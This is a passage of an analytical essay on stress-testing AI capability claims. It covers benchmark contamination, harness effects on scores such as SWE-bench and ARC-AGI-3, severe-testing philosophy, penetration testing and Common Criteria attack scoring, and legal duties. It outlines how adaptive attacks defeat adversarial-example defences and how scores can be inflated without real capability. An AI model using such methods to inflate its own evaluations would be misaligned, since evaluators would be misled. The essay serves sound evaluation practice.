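# Destructive testing of AI capability claims: what an evaluator must try to break before accepting one

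## What it means to test a claim destructively

Developers, buyers and regulators of AI systems all use capability claims, which are statements that a named system can, or cannot, do a kind of task under stated conditions at a stated rate. "This model can fix real software faults" is incomplete because it lacks the conditions and the rate. Destructive testing of a capability claim is designed to make the claim fail if it is false. It does not change the model. The more common practice is confirmatory benchmarking, in which an evaluator runs the system on a fixed set of tasks and treats a good score as support for the claim, without looking for other causes of the score.

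### Two evaluators and one claim

Suppose that two evaluators, a benchmarker and a breaker, take up the claim about software faults.

The benchmarker uses a benchmark, which *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines as a standardized suite of curated datasets, specific tasks and predefined success metrics. For this claim the usual choice has been SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 problems, checked by humans, from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The model receives a project's code and a description of the fault and writes a change, and automated tests check whether the change works. Software called a harness gives the model its tasks and tools, runs it and scores what it returns. If the score is 75%, the benchmarker reports that the model can fix three in four real faults.

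The breaker starts from the same 75% and asks what else could have produced it. Each answer is a rival explanation, a way the model could have achieved the reported result without the claimed capability. One is contamination, which means that the model's training data included the test's problems or answers. This could have happened here because the projects and their repairs are public. Another is a shortcut, a feature of the test that gives the right answer without the skill the test is meant to measure, such as a copy of the repaired code left somewhere in the project's files. According to *The Role of Rigor*, a high score can support a general conclusion only if both are absent, meaning that the model did not train on the benchmark's data and did learn the concepts the benchmark is about.

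An evaluator trying to break a claim also has to consider why a score might be too low. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget an evaluator uses to draw out a model's best performance, and poor elicitation can make a capable model look incapable. The harness, which is the software around the model, can also affect the score. Epoch AI runs only the 484 problems that work on its own infrastructure, and it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. Its scores from before and after that month may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

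Several groups have tested SWE-bench Verified destructively. OpenAI, which published the benchmark in August 2024, calls it "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its evaluators also audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working repairs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a polemic on the limits of AI, concludes from this that the score measured, to a material degree, training configuration and quirks in the harness.

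The audit alone cannot support that conclusion. The auditors looked at problems the model kept failing, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A test that rejects a working repair lowers a score, so it can't explain a high one, whereas contamination raises scores. A near-perfect score on this benchmark therefore needs more explanation than a middling one, because some of the last points are hard to earn honestly.

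METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested a different rival explanation, that a change might pass the automated tests and still be one that no project would want. Four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that roughly half of the test-passing changes would not have been accepted into the project. Because maintainers are themselves inconsistent, the researchers included known-good human changes in the review to establish a normal standard, as LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports. METR's figure holds after an adjustment for this inconsistency.

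A result breaks a claim if it is reproducible, falls within the claim's scope, and contradicts the claim. METR's result breaks the claim that the model writes repairs maintainers would accept at that rate, but it is outside the scope of a claim that the model writes repairs that pass a project's tests. METR itself concludes only that a naive reading of the score may overstate how useful the agents are. It does not claim to have found a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

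Moving to a newer benchmark doesn't settle whether a capability claim is true either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months. A benchmarker would report this as a leap in capability, which it may well be, but leaked answers could also produce a rise this steep. OpenAI later audited this set for flaws too.

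### Where the word comes from

In materials engineering, a destructive test loads a part until it fails. A tensile test, for example, pulls a sample apart to find its breaking strength and how far it stretches first. The method suits mass-produced parts, because losing a few samples costs little and the rest of the batch should behave the same way.

Glenford Myers applied the idea to programming in *The Art of Software Testing* (1979; third edition 2012). He complained that most programmers think of testing as a way to show that a program has no errors or does its job, definitions he called "upside-down". His chapter *The Psychology of Testing* instead defines testing as "the process of executing a program with the intent of finding errors". By this definition, a test case succeeds when it makes the program fail, and one that yields correct output and finds no errors is "unsuccessful", a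 remark highlighted by yegor256 (2014) in *Art of Software Testing*. Communications of the ACM also quotes Myers describing testing as a "destructive, even sadistic, process".

Myers's reason was psychological. People who set out to show that a program works tend, without noticing, to choose test data that let it work, while people who set out to show that it has errors choose data with a better chance of exposing them. Much of his practical advice follows from this. Testers should write down the expected output before they run anything, because otherwise they risk, as *Software Testing Principles* puts it, "the eye seeing what it wants to see". Programmers should not test their own programs, since a programmer who misread the specification while writing the code will misread it again while writing the tests. Testers should also check whether a program does things it shouldn't. A payroll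 program that pays everyone correctly but also prints cheques for employees who don't exist is faulty. A developer who chooses the benchmarks for its own product launch is in the same position as a programmer who tests their own program.

The book marked a change in software testing. In their history of the field, David Gelperin and Bill Hetzel call 1957 to 1978 the demonstration-oriented period and say a destruction-oriented period began in 1979.

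Not everybody accepted Myers's definition, and it goes wrong if a tester takes it literally. A writer in Datamation describes a colleague who wanted to throw away most of her regression tests, which check whether old faults have returned, because they had failed to find errors. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, from a guide to the profession's body of knowledge, defines testing more mildly as verifying that a program behaves as expected on a finite set of cases. In *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008), Bertrand Meyer agrees with Myers's definition ("To test a program is to try to make it fail") but cautions that wanting to find faults doesn't guarantee finding them, which Myers's emphasis on psychology might lead one to forget. He points out that random inputs often beat strategies that clever testers devised, so testers should judge a strategy by the number of faults it uncovers over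 time, for instance on software whose faults the researchers already know. AI evaluators can do much the same with planted flaws, which are known defects put in on purpose to measure how often testers find them.

When an honest search turns up nothing, the standard response is the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. He was replying to Alan Perlis, who had suggested at a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969 that a number of well-studied test cases would exhaust the testing problem. The exchange appears in the conference proceedings, *Software Engineering Techniques*, edited by Buxton and Randell (1970).

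Dijkstra used arithmetic to argue that testing can't show a program is free of bugs. *Notes on Structured Programming* takes the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, checking them all would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a negligible fraction of the pairs, and whole classes of critical cases may go untried. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testers can try every input when there are few enough. Nobody can do that with a language model, which accepts any text. Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the program's structure that if some cases work, the others must. Evaluators of neural networks mostly can't do this, because nobody wrote the network's inner workings as a design that they could check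 line by line.

A single counterexample disproves a mathematical conjecture, and Dijkstra (1970), in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, mocked programmers who protested that a failure was only a very special case. A version of that defence is legitimate when a capability claim includes a rate. A model claimed to fix 75% of faults is expected to fail on a quarter of them, so one failure does not disprove the claim. To disprove it, an evaluator needs either a pattern of failures that the rate does not allow or evidence that the successes came from something other than the claimed capability.

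### When a pass counts for something

If tests can't prove a claim, we need to explain why passing them should count in its favour. The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that scientists should put their claims to tests that could refute them, and he spoke of the severity of such tests. Deborah Mayo, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), thinks he never adequately defined severity, and she supplies a definition. Her weakest requirement is that we have no evidence for a claim if we have done nothing to rule out the ways it may be false. She calls a result "bad evidence, no test" when the method was practically certain to agree with the claim whether or not the claim was true. According to the full title of her talk *Severe Testing* (2019), a conjecture passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes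 Factor Tests* (2025), she uses "severity" to mean that probability. Some Bayesian statisticians dispute how she formalises the idea, but they also give a claim extra credit when it makes a risky prediction that turns out to be correct.

Mayo gives a cautionary example from medicine. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University that were supposed to match each person's chemotherapy to the tumour. The trials relied on a prediction model by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins. Developers normally test such a model by holding back part of the data while building it, then checking how well the model predicts that part. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers kept only the samples that fitted the model best and removed over half of the original samples. Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the test data separate from the data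 used to build the model and found that it did no better than chance. Potti objected that they had not used his method. He was right about that, but his method was flawed because it could hardly have shown that the model was bad.

A contaminated benchmark has the same defect. If the answers were in the training data, the model would score well whether or not it had the capability. An evaluator who says that such a run has not tested the claim is judging the run, and may still think the model can probably fix software faults. Mayo insists on this distinction between a claim that is probable and one that is well tested, giving the example of physicists who thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they regarded its existence as well tested, around 2012.

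Benchmarks can still support a capability claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats a capability as something hidden that evaluators infer from scores, much as psychologists infer traits from test results, and such an inference can be well or badly supported. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that a benchmark fails if a system that lacks the claimed mechanism can satisfy it. Kalaitzidis wants evaluators to start with the claim, work out what the capability requires, and then ask whether the proposed test can distinguish the capability from simpler imitations. That order is right, but not every claim needs the emphasis on mechanism. Someone who wants faults repaired may not mind how the model does it, provided that it will also repair next month's faults.

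*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) shows how small a change can make a benchmark a destructive test. It keeps the tasks, answer keys and scores, and adds cases that would expose a false claim. The benchmark has AI agents answer scientific questions from data, and the claim being tested is that a correct answer shows the agent derived its conclusion from the data supplied in that run. The researchers ran the agents on the original data, on versions with the relevant evidence removed, and on versions with it reversed. In one case, they deleted a gene from a single-cell dataset. An agent that works from the data should qualify its answer when the evidence is removed and reverse it when the evidence is reversed, whereas an agent reciting what it learned in training will give the same answer each time. Accuracy that took these responses into account was only 41%, and it ranked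 the agents very differently from ordinary accuracy.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) bases a statistical test on the medical placebo. The investigator looks for an effect where it should not appear. Coston's example is a university admissions algorithm, which should predict applicants' performance better than it predicts their race or gender. The test established this for gender but not for race. The closest equivalent to a placebo for a benchmark is a null agent, a program that does none of the intended work. The evaluator runs it to see what score the harness gives it.

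Whether a test is destructive depends on what the evaluator was trying to do and how the cases serve that purpose. A hostile format alone does not make a test severe. A team that spends one afternoon typing awkward requests at a model and finds nothing wrong may have had little chance of finding anything.

| | Confirmatory benchmarking | Destructive testing |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Obtain a score that supports the claim | Make the claim fail if it is false |
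| Choice of cases | A fixed set, the same for every system | Cases on which the claim and a rival explanation predict different results |
| Who chooses them | The benchmark's designers, and often the developer who decides which benchmarks to report | Someone with nothing to lose if the claim fails |
| What a pass means | The system reached this score on these tasks | The claim held up where a false one would probably have failed |
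| When to stop | When the set runs out | When the testers have a confirmed break, or have carried out every attack they planned |

Testing on a fixed set ends when the cases run out, but a search for faults has no natural stopping point. Myers calculated that one small program had about 100 trillion paths, which would take roughly a billion years to test at five minutes each. He concluded that testers should aim to find the most errors with a limited number of cases. However long they search, testers who hunt for the worst cases learn that a system can fail but not how often its users will see it fail. To estimate that rate, they need operational testing, which draws cases as they occur in actual use.

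### The obligation

Calling for a destructive test of a claim means proposing that the evaluator not accept it until someone has made a specified attempt to break it and reported that attempt. Some fields, including security certification, already have such rules. For AI capability claims in general, "destructive testing" is only a descriptive phrase that no standard appears to define, so anyone who uses it has to say exactly what the testers tried.

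An evaluator can withhold acceptance of a claim without rejecting it. In Coston's procedure, an algorithm receives the unfavourable verdict by default unless it meets the requirements for the favourable one, but Coston treats the unfavourable verdict as inconclusive rather than as proof that the algorithm is invalid. A capability claim that nobody has tried to break is likewise unresolved.

The word "specified" is there to prevent a sceptic from holding out for ever by always demanding one more test, which a developer might reasonably object to. The parties agree beforehand which rival explanations the testers will investigate, what access they will have and how long they will spend. Once the testers have done this and reported their findings, including failed attacks, a sceptic who still refuses to accept the claim needs a new rival explanation, not just a request for more testing. The testers'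 work also needs checking, because Myers's point about goals applies as much to people who want to see a failure as to people who want to see a success. A tester who is paid for each break will be tempted to count a crashed harness, or a correct repair that a bad test rejected, as the model's mistake.

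## Where testers are already obliged to try to break a claim

Computer security, machine-learning research and the law all have rules or customs that oblige someone to attack a claim, or at least test it, before others rely on it. These differ in what triggers the duty, who must carry it out, how hard that person must try, and what result blocks acceptance.

### Tiger teams and the flaw hypothesis method

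In the 1970s, "tiger teams" of specialists tried to break into computer systems with the owners' permission. Two US Air Force officers did similar work on Multics, an operating system that let many people share one computer, in a study that ran from March 1972 to June 1973 (Karger and Schell, 1974, *Multics Security Evaluation*). In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) write that the study found significant vulnerabilities even though Multics was more secure than other systems of its day, and than those of 2002. They think the study's more important result was to show how malicious software could subvert the system's protections, for example through a trapdoor, which is a hidden way in.

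Trapdoors also show why a failed search proves little. *Testing*, a paper on the limits of security testing, discusses a trapdoor in the Unix operating system that Ken Thompson described. Thompson modified the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, so that the source code of both Unix and the compiler contained no trace of the trapdoor. Other people found it essentially impossible to locate even after he told them it was there. An inspector who read all of that source code could have honestly but wrongly reported that there was no trapdoor.

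Clark Weissman devised a more orderly way to search, called the flaw hypothesis method. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, describes it as the earliest and most widely used approach to penetration testing, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find ways past its security. An ordinary test checks that the system does what its specification promises. A flaw, in Weissman's sense, is an exploitable capability that the specification doesn't mention, so testers have no document from which to derive their tests and must guess what the flaws might be. They work in four stages:

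1. **Generating hypotheses.** The testers list suspected flaws. They draw on past break-ins, unclear parts of the design, incompletely defined interfaces, the state of the system when it starts up, operators' habits and likely coding errors.
2. **Confirming them.** The testers rank their suspicions, work through most of them on paper and try some on the live system.
3. **Generalising.** From each confirmed flaw, the testers look for others like it.
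4. **Eliminating.** Somebody repairs the flaws. UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, marks this stage "maybe", because testers usually leave the repairs to others.

Weissman wants the team to look for flaws rather than "booty". Stealing one secret file shows that the system can fail, but if the team also explains how the theft worked, it can find the other files exposed in the same way.

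The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1983, known as the Orange Book, rated how far a system could be trusted with sensitive information. It required penetration tests for any system seeking one of the top three ratings (B2, B3 and A1). Government evaluators at the National Computer Security Center tested commercial products, although vendors often attacked their own products first. The vendor had to hand over a copy of the system and could not change it during the test, even to repair flaws. The testers had to assume the worst case, a hostile insider with permission to use the system. According to Weissman, a system could earn one of these ratings only if the evaluators completed the tests without finding a security flaw.

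Weissman himself raises the obvious objection to such a rule. Penetration testing "can not prove or even demonstrate that a system is flawless", because it is only as thorough as the team's talent, knowledge and diligence. He claims only that it puts a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an intruder would need. If a skilled team with full documentation fails to get in, a less skilled intruder with less information will probably fail too, but the buyer learns nothing about intruders who are better than the team. UC Davis goes further and teaches that a penetration study is useful for its documentation and conclusions, not for the success or failure of the attempt. For an acceptance decision, this is true only of failed attempts, which provide very little evidence until the team has said what it tried. A successful penetration refutes the claim that the system keeps intruders out,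 however badly the team documents it.

Weissman also argues that the US Navy should keep penetration testing out of its acceptance tests, which decide whether it takes delivery of a system. An acceptance test checks a product against its specification, whereas a search for unspecified flaws has no end, and "no sensible, credible vendor could bid on a task without end". The government's position was that a vendor who bids for a contract accepts the security requirement along with the price and the schedule. In the recent cases Weissman knew of, penetration tests came before acceptance when the government was reimbursing the vendor's costs, and after acceptance when the vendor had agreed a fixed price. His objection to an endless task is fair, but a contract can meet it by limiting the effort required.

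### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, set that limit by specifying in advance how capable an attacker the product must resist. The current instructions for evaluators are in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) by atsec, a company that carries out such evaluations, most new evaluations could no longer use the previous version after 30 June 2024.

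The duty begins when a developer submits a product for certification. The developer writes a Security Target, which lists the security functions they claim for the product, the conditions in which people will use it, and the level of assurance sought. An evaluator at an accredited laboratory must then independently search for weaknesses and attack the product. The developer supplies the design documents and, at higher assurance levels, the source code.

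A guide by IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, sets out the work in order. While reading the documents, the evaluator notes areas of concern, such as an unusually complicated interface. The evaluator then searches public sources and the design for possible vulnerabilities, and discards those that the stated conditions of use would prevent. For each remaining vulnerability, the evaluator plans an attack and estimates its difficulty. After this planning, the evaluator tries the attacks, skipping any that are obviously harder than the chosen level covers, and reaches a verdict.

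The evaluator goes through a list of general ways in which security fails, so that the search doesn't depend on inspiration. IPA applies the list to a product that asks for a password. An intruder might bypass the check by typing in the address of an inner page, or tamper with the program by entering data that makes it run the intruder's commands. The intruder could also attack the check directly by guessing passwords, or monitor the network and read a password in transit. Finally, poor instructions might lead the product's owner to misuse it, for example by running it with the limit on guesses switched off. The evaluator also tries to break the countermeasures. If the developer says that encryption prevents eavesdropping, the evaluator confirms that someone has tested the encryption and then looks for ways to defeat it.

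The levels of effort run from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, where AVA stands for vulnerability assessment and VAN for vulnerability analysis. Each level corresponds to an attacker with a given "attack potential", a score for what an attack requires. The table combines the requirements in Common Criteria with descriptions of the search for vulnerabilities from the previous version (2017) of its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*.

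| Level | How the evaluator searches | Attacker the product must resist | A successful attack fails the product if it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public information on known weaknesses | Basic | 0–9 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also an unstructured analysis that draws on general kinds of weakness | Basic | 0–9 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | A focused analysis that follows up areas of concern | Enhanced-Basic | 0–13 |
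| AVA_VAN.4 | A methodical analysis, planned in advance | Moderate | 0–19 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | A methodical analysis, planned in advance | High | 0–24 |

To score an attack, the evaluator adds up points for five factors. These are the values in Common Criteria:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for a day or less, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for limits of two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
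| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is not possible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers the whole effort, from suspecting the weakness to carrying out the attack. "Restricted" knowledge is what a developer shares with other organisations under a confidentiality agreement, while only a few individuals hold "critical" knowledge. "Multiple experts" means experts in different fields, such as cryptography and hardware.

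In an example from IPA, an expert finds an attack tool on the internet, modifies it and breaks into a product within two weeks. The attack scores 2 points for time, 6 for expertise, none for knowledge because the information is public, none for opportunity because access is unlimited, and 4 for equipment because the modified tool counts as specialised, for a total of 12. The product passes at AVA_VAN.2, where only attacks scoring 9 or less count against it, but fails at AVA_VAN.3, where the limit is 13. The same successful break-in leads to different results because a developer who seeks AVA_VAN.2 claims only that the product resists a Basic attacker.

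Suppose somebody then publishes a version of the tool that works on the product without modification. A merely proficient person can now break in within a day, using standard equipment, and the total falls to 3. The product fails at every level, although nobody has changed it. IPA therefore tells evaluators to use information current on the day of the evaluation and not to rely on a similar past evaluation.

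Even the official worked example in Common Criteria shows how much judgement the scoring leaves to the evaluator. Users choose a pass number of four to six digits, with no digit repeated and no runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. The worst case is a four-digit number, which has 5,026 possibilities. The system locks after six wrong guesses but resets the count every five minutes, so an intruder can make 60 guesses an hour without being locked out and will find the number in about 42 hours on average. Common Criteria scores this attack at 1. Its own table apparently gives a score of 2, with one point for taking more than a day and another for "easy" access. The product fails either way, but one point could change the verdict on a product near a boundary.

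A product fails the assessment if even one successful attack scores within the chosen level, however many other attacks it withstood. The evaluator must document each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it and get an equivalent result. When a suspected weakness turns out not to exist, the evaluator should work out whether the suspicion was mistaken or the developer's documents were wrong. The report to the certifying body describes the approach, configuration, depth and results of the testing, so a reader can judge how extensive the search was.

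Evaluators mostly don't examine attacks above the chosen level. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs Sweden's certification scheme, notes that an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation would not consider attacks that require Moderate attack potential or higher. Above the tested level, the evaluator has to report known weaknesses only if they fall in the next category up, Enhanced-Basic. A buyer who reads "certified" without checking the level will assume that much more was tested than actually was.

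The Security Target also limits what counts as a failure in two ways. IPA explains that a fault that lets an attacker crash the product counts only if it compromises a security function the developer listed. A weakness also doesn't count if the stated conditions of use would prevent an attacker from exploiting it. These exclusions are reasonable if the buyer will meet those conditions, for example by keeping the product in a locked room. But they also give a developer whose product fails a test a reason to rewrite the conditions instead of fixing the product.

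In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, slides for an international Common Criteria conference, Ruiz Gualda (2009) complains that finding an attack improves a product only if the developer then modifies it. The product stays as insecure as it was if the attack scores above the chosen level, or if the developer changes the stated operating environment instead. His main objection is that the scoring lags behind real attackers, and he puts the real world "two steps in front" of the Common Criteria. A laboratory has limited resources and whatever expertise its staff have, whereas he credits outside attackers with unlimited resources and expert skill. He also criticises a rule that evaluators at the two lowest levels need not know about specific conference papers or detailed university theses, which attackers are free to read.

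These are one practitioner's slides from 2009, and they don't measure how often certified products were broken by attacks that had been dismissed under the scoring. But the 2017 edition of Common Criteria still included the exemption for conference papers. It also states that the point values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies, and the 2022 edition kept the same values. The criticism applies most to products that anyone can buy and take apart. Ruiz Gualda expects laboratories to do better with products in restricted environments, where outsiders also struggle to get access and information.

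An AI evaluator can use the same method without the numbers. The agreement the parties make before testing can state how much effort the claim should withstand, and the tester then reports how much effort each successful attack took. Each result needs a date because the lag will be worse for AI, where a published prompt or tool can make last month's difficult attack trivial.

### Attacks designed for the defence

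The Common Criteria leave the quality of an attack largely to the evaluator, but machine-learning researchers have a norm for it. The norm developed around adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, an attacker might change a few pixels in a photograph of a cat so that an image classifier labels it a dog. Under the norm, researchers who propose a defence should test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed against that particular defence with full knowledge of how it works.

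Suppose a standard attack finds harmful alterations by calculating which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, and a defence adds a processing step that makes this calculation useless. The attack then fails, and the researchers report a robust model, although the harmful alterations are all still there. An adaptive attacker notices the extra step, replaces it with an approximation that permits the calculation, and finds the alterations. The first experiment had almost no chance of exposing a false claim because the defence was bound to stop the attack it used. Researchers have broken many published defences this way, including some that their inventors had tested in good faith.

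Researchers who publish a defence are obliged to try to break it themselves, and then the task passes to anyone else who wants to try. No rule sets how much effort they must make, and the only sanction is the opinion of reviewers and colleagues, so a weakly tested defence can still be published. Capability claims can be weakly tested in the same way. A standard way for a developer to test whether contamination explains a result is to search the training data for exact copies of the test questions, but this search can't detect questions that appear only in paraphrase or translation.

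### Duties in law

AI developers have a legal duty to test a system for the harm it might do, and a separate legal duty to have evidence for any ability they advertise. People easily confuse the two.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55 puts the duty to test on the developer making the claim, whereas the Common Criteria put it on an outside laboratory. The Act sets no level of effort comparable to AVA_VAN, and the required standard changes as the state of the art does.

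Developers may sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show compliance. Signatories commit to drawing out a model's capabilities fully enough to avoid underestimating them, and to using independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. They also set an acceptable level of risk in advance and commit not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. This comes close to letting a test result block acceptance, although the developer sets the limit. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines.

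None of this obliges a developer to test its own claims about what its model does well. Article 55 gives the developer of a large model strong reasons to try to disprove the claim that the model cannot help someone make a biological weapon. But if the developer also claims that the model repairs three in four software faults, it can satisfy Article 55 without checking that claim, because the claim poses no systemic risk if it is false.

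Advertising law covers that second claim. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims about their products before publishing them. What counts as reasonable depends on factors such as the kind of product, the cost of obtaining proof and the consequences if the claim is false. An advertiser who mentions a particular level of proof, for instance by writing "tests show", must have that proof.

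Under this doctrine, the FTC doesn't have to show that a product fails, only that the company had no adequate grounds for saying that it works. The law therefore treats an unsupported claim much as a destructive tester treats an untested one, by not assuming it is true. But it doesn't require anyone to try to break the claim. A company with a competent confirmatory study may well have met its legal duty while leaving a serious rival explanation unexamined.

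### When the duty should bind an AI evaluator

Outside these cases, an evaluator has to decide whether a capability claim needs a destructive test. Testing every claim to destruction would waste effort that the important ones need. The precedents support a rule with two conditions, and the duty should bind when both hold:

- **A mistake would be costly.** Accepting a false claim would do serious harm, or nobody could reverse the decision that rests on it.
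- **The evidence is easy to doubt.** The claimant gains from the result, or the score could easily have come about without the capability.

High stakes or a decision that is hard to reverse can each be reason enough to attack a claim seriously. A company that tries an AI coding assistant on a monthly subscription, with its own programmers reviewing every change, risks little by believing an inflated score, because it will find out within weeks and can cancel. The same company takes a larger risk if it lays off the reviewers, since it may not be able to hire them back. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot retrieve the copies. If the decision to publish depends on a claim that the model cannot do something dangerous, the claim deserves a serious attack even if the developer thinks it is very probably true.

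The claimant's interest matters for the reason Myers gave against letting programmers test their own work. If the claimant has nothing to gain, that worry goes away but the others remain. A university group with no stake in a model can still report a score that is due entirely to leaked answers, because contamination can happen without anyone intending it.

An evaluator can use the five factors of attack potential to estimate what somebody would need to get the same score without the capability. For a public benchmark with public answers, the point total is close to zero, because ordinary collection of training data could produce the score by accident, with no expertise or privileged knowledge. For tasks that an independent group wrote last week and kept on its own machines, somebody would have to steal the questions or guess their pattern. The comparison is rough, and nobody has calibrated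 the points for this use, but it gives both sides something more specific to argue about than whether they trust the benchmark.

The rule must also specify how hard to try, or it will have the same fault that Weissman found in open-ended acceptance tests. An evaluator should set the effort according to how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. A day spent on the two most likely rival explanations might be enough for a tool whose errors are easy to fix, while an irreversible decision might require weeks of work by people with access to the model and its training records. A claimant who thinks this is too much testing can narrow the claim, as a developer does by seeking a lower AVA_VAN level, provided that the claimant also advertises only the narrower claim.

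## Stating the claim so that it can fail, and choosing who tests it

Someone has to write a claim out in full before anyone can narrow or attack it, and companies rarely do this in their announcements. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the ceiling of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a score of 99.9%. On the same day, ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, published that score alongside a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same set of games. Both scores are correct, but they support different claims.

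### Six fields to fill in

A testable claim specifies the exact system (model, harness, tools and budget), the kind of task, the conditions, the success rate, the comparison, and what is out of scope. To specify these for Astra, an evaluator has to know what the benchmark measures and how the two runs differed.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the tasks as unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal and how the game works by trying things. The score reflects how few actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, not the share of games won. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

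The two runs differed in what information the model retained. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, Provider Adapter, uses the context management that OpenAI designed for its models. This preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

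OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much this matters for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

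| Field | Claim that the 62.7% supports | Claim that the 99.9% supports |
|---|---|---|
| System | Astra at maximum reasoning effort on the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098 | Astra at high reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $18,817 |
| Kind of task | Unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize's semi-private set | The same |
| Conditions | No instructions; the model keeps only its own notes | No instructions; the model also keeps its private reasoning, and software condenses long conversations |
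| Success rate | 62.7% on the efficiency score, the best of six effort settings | 99.9% on the same score, also the best of six |
| Comparison | Other models on the standard harness, such as GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% | The human baseline |
| Outside the scope | What Astra can do with OpenAI's memory features | How Astra compares with models on the standard harness |

The first claim is that Astra, with a plain interface and only its own notes, learns unfamiliar puzzle games far better than Sol did under the same conditions. The second is that Astra, with its maker's memory features switched on, learns nearly all of these games and plays them in about as few actions as a typical successful human. To support the human comparison, ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that figure comes from the maximum-effort run, which scored 98.6%, not from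 the run that scored 99.9%.

Comparing two models' scores from different harnesses produces a claim that no test supports. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that most people saw Astra's 99.9% compared with Sol's 7.8%, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. Those figures make Astra's score almost 13 times Sol's, but on the same harness it is eight times Sol's, which is still a very large jump.

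OpenAI and ARC Prize prefer different harnesses. OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings that best match real use. ARC Prize thinks that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system able to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, should manage with the minimal interface. It now reports both scores. A company considering building on Astra should care more about the score under OpenAI's preferred settings, because any developer can switch on the same features. A researcher comparing models needs the score from the standard, minimal harness. But a low score on that harness is weak evidence that a model *cannot* learn such games, as Sol's tripled score shows.

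Neither claim extends to general intelligence. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Astra's 99.9% isn't unique either. According to The Next Web, a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

### What a score assumes

Even with all six fields filled in, the claim depends on an assumption about how scores relate to ability. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already has a theory of what capability means, and that most evaluators leave theirs unstated.

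The usual practice of averaging right answers comes from classical test theory, an early 20th-century model of human testing:

φ = θ + ε

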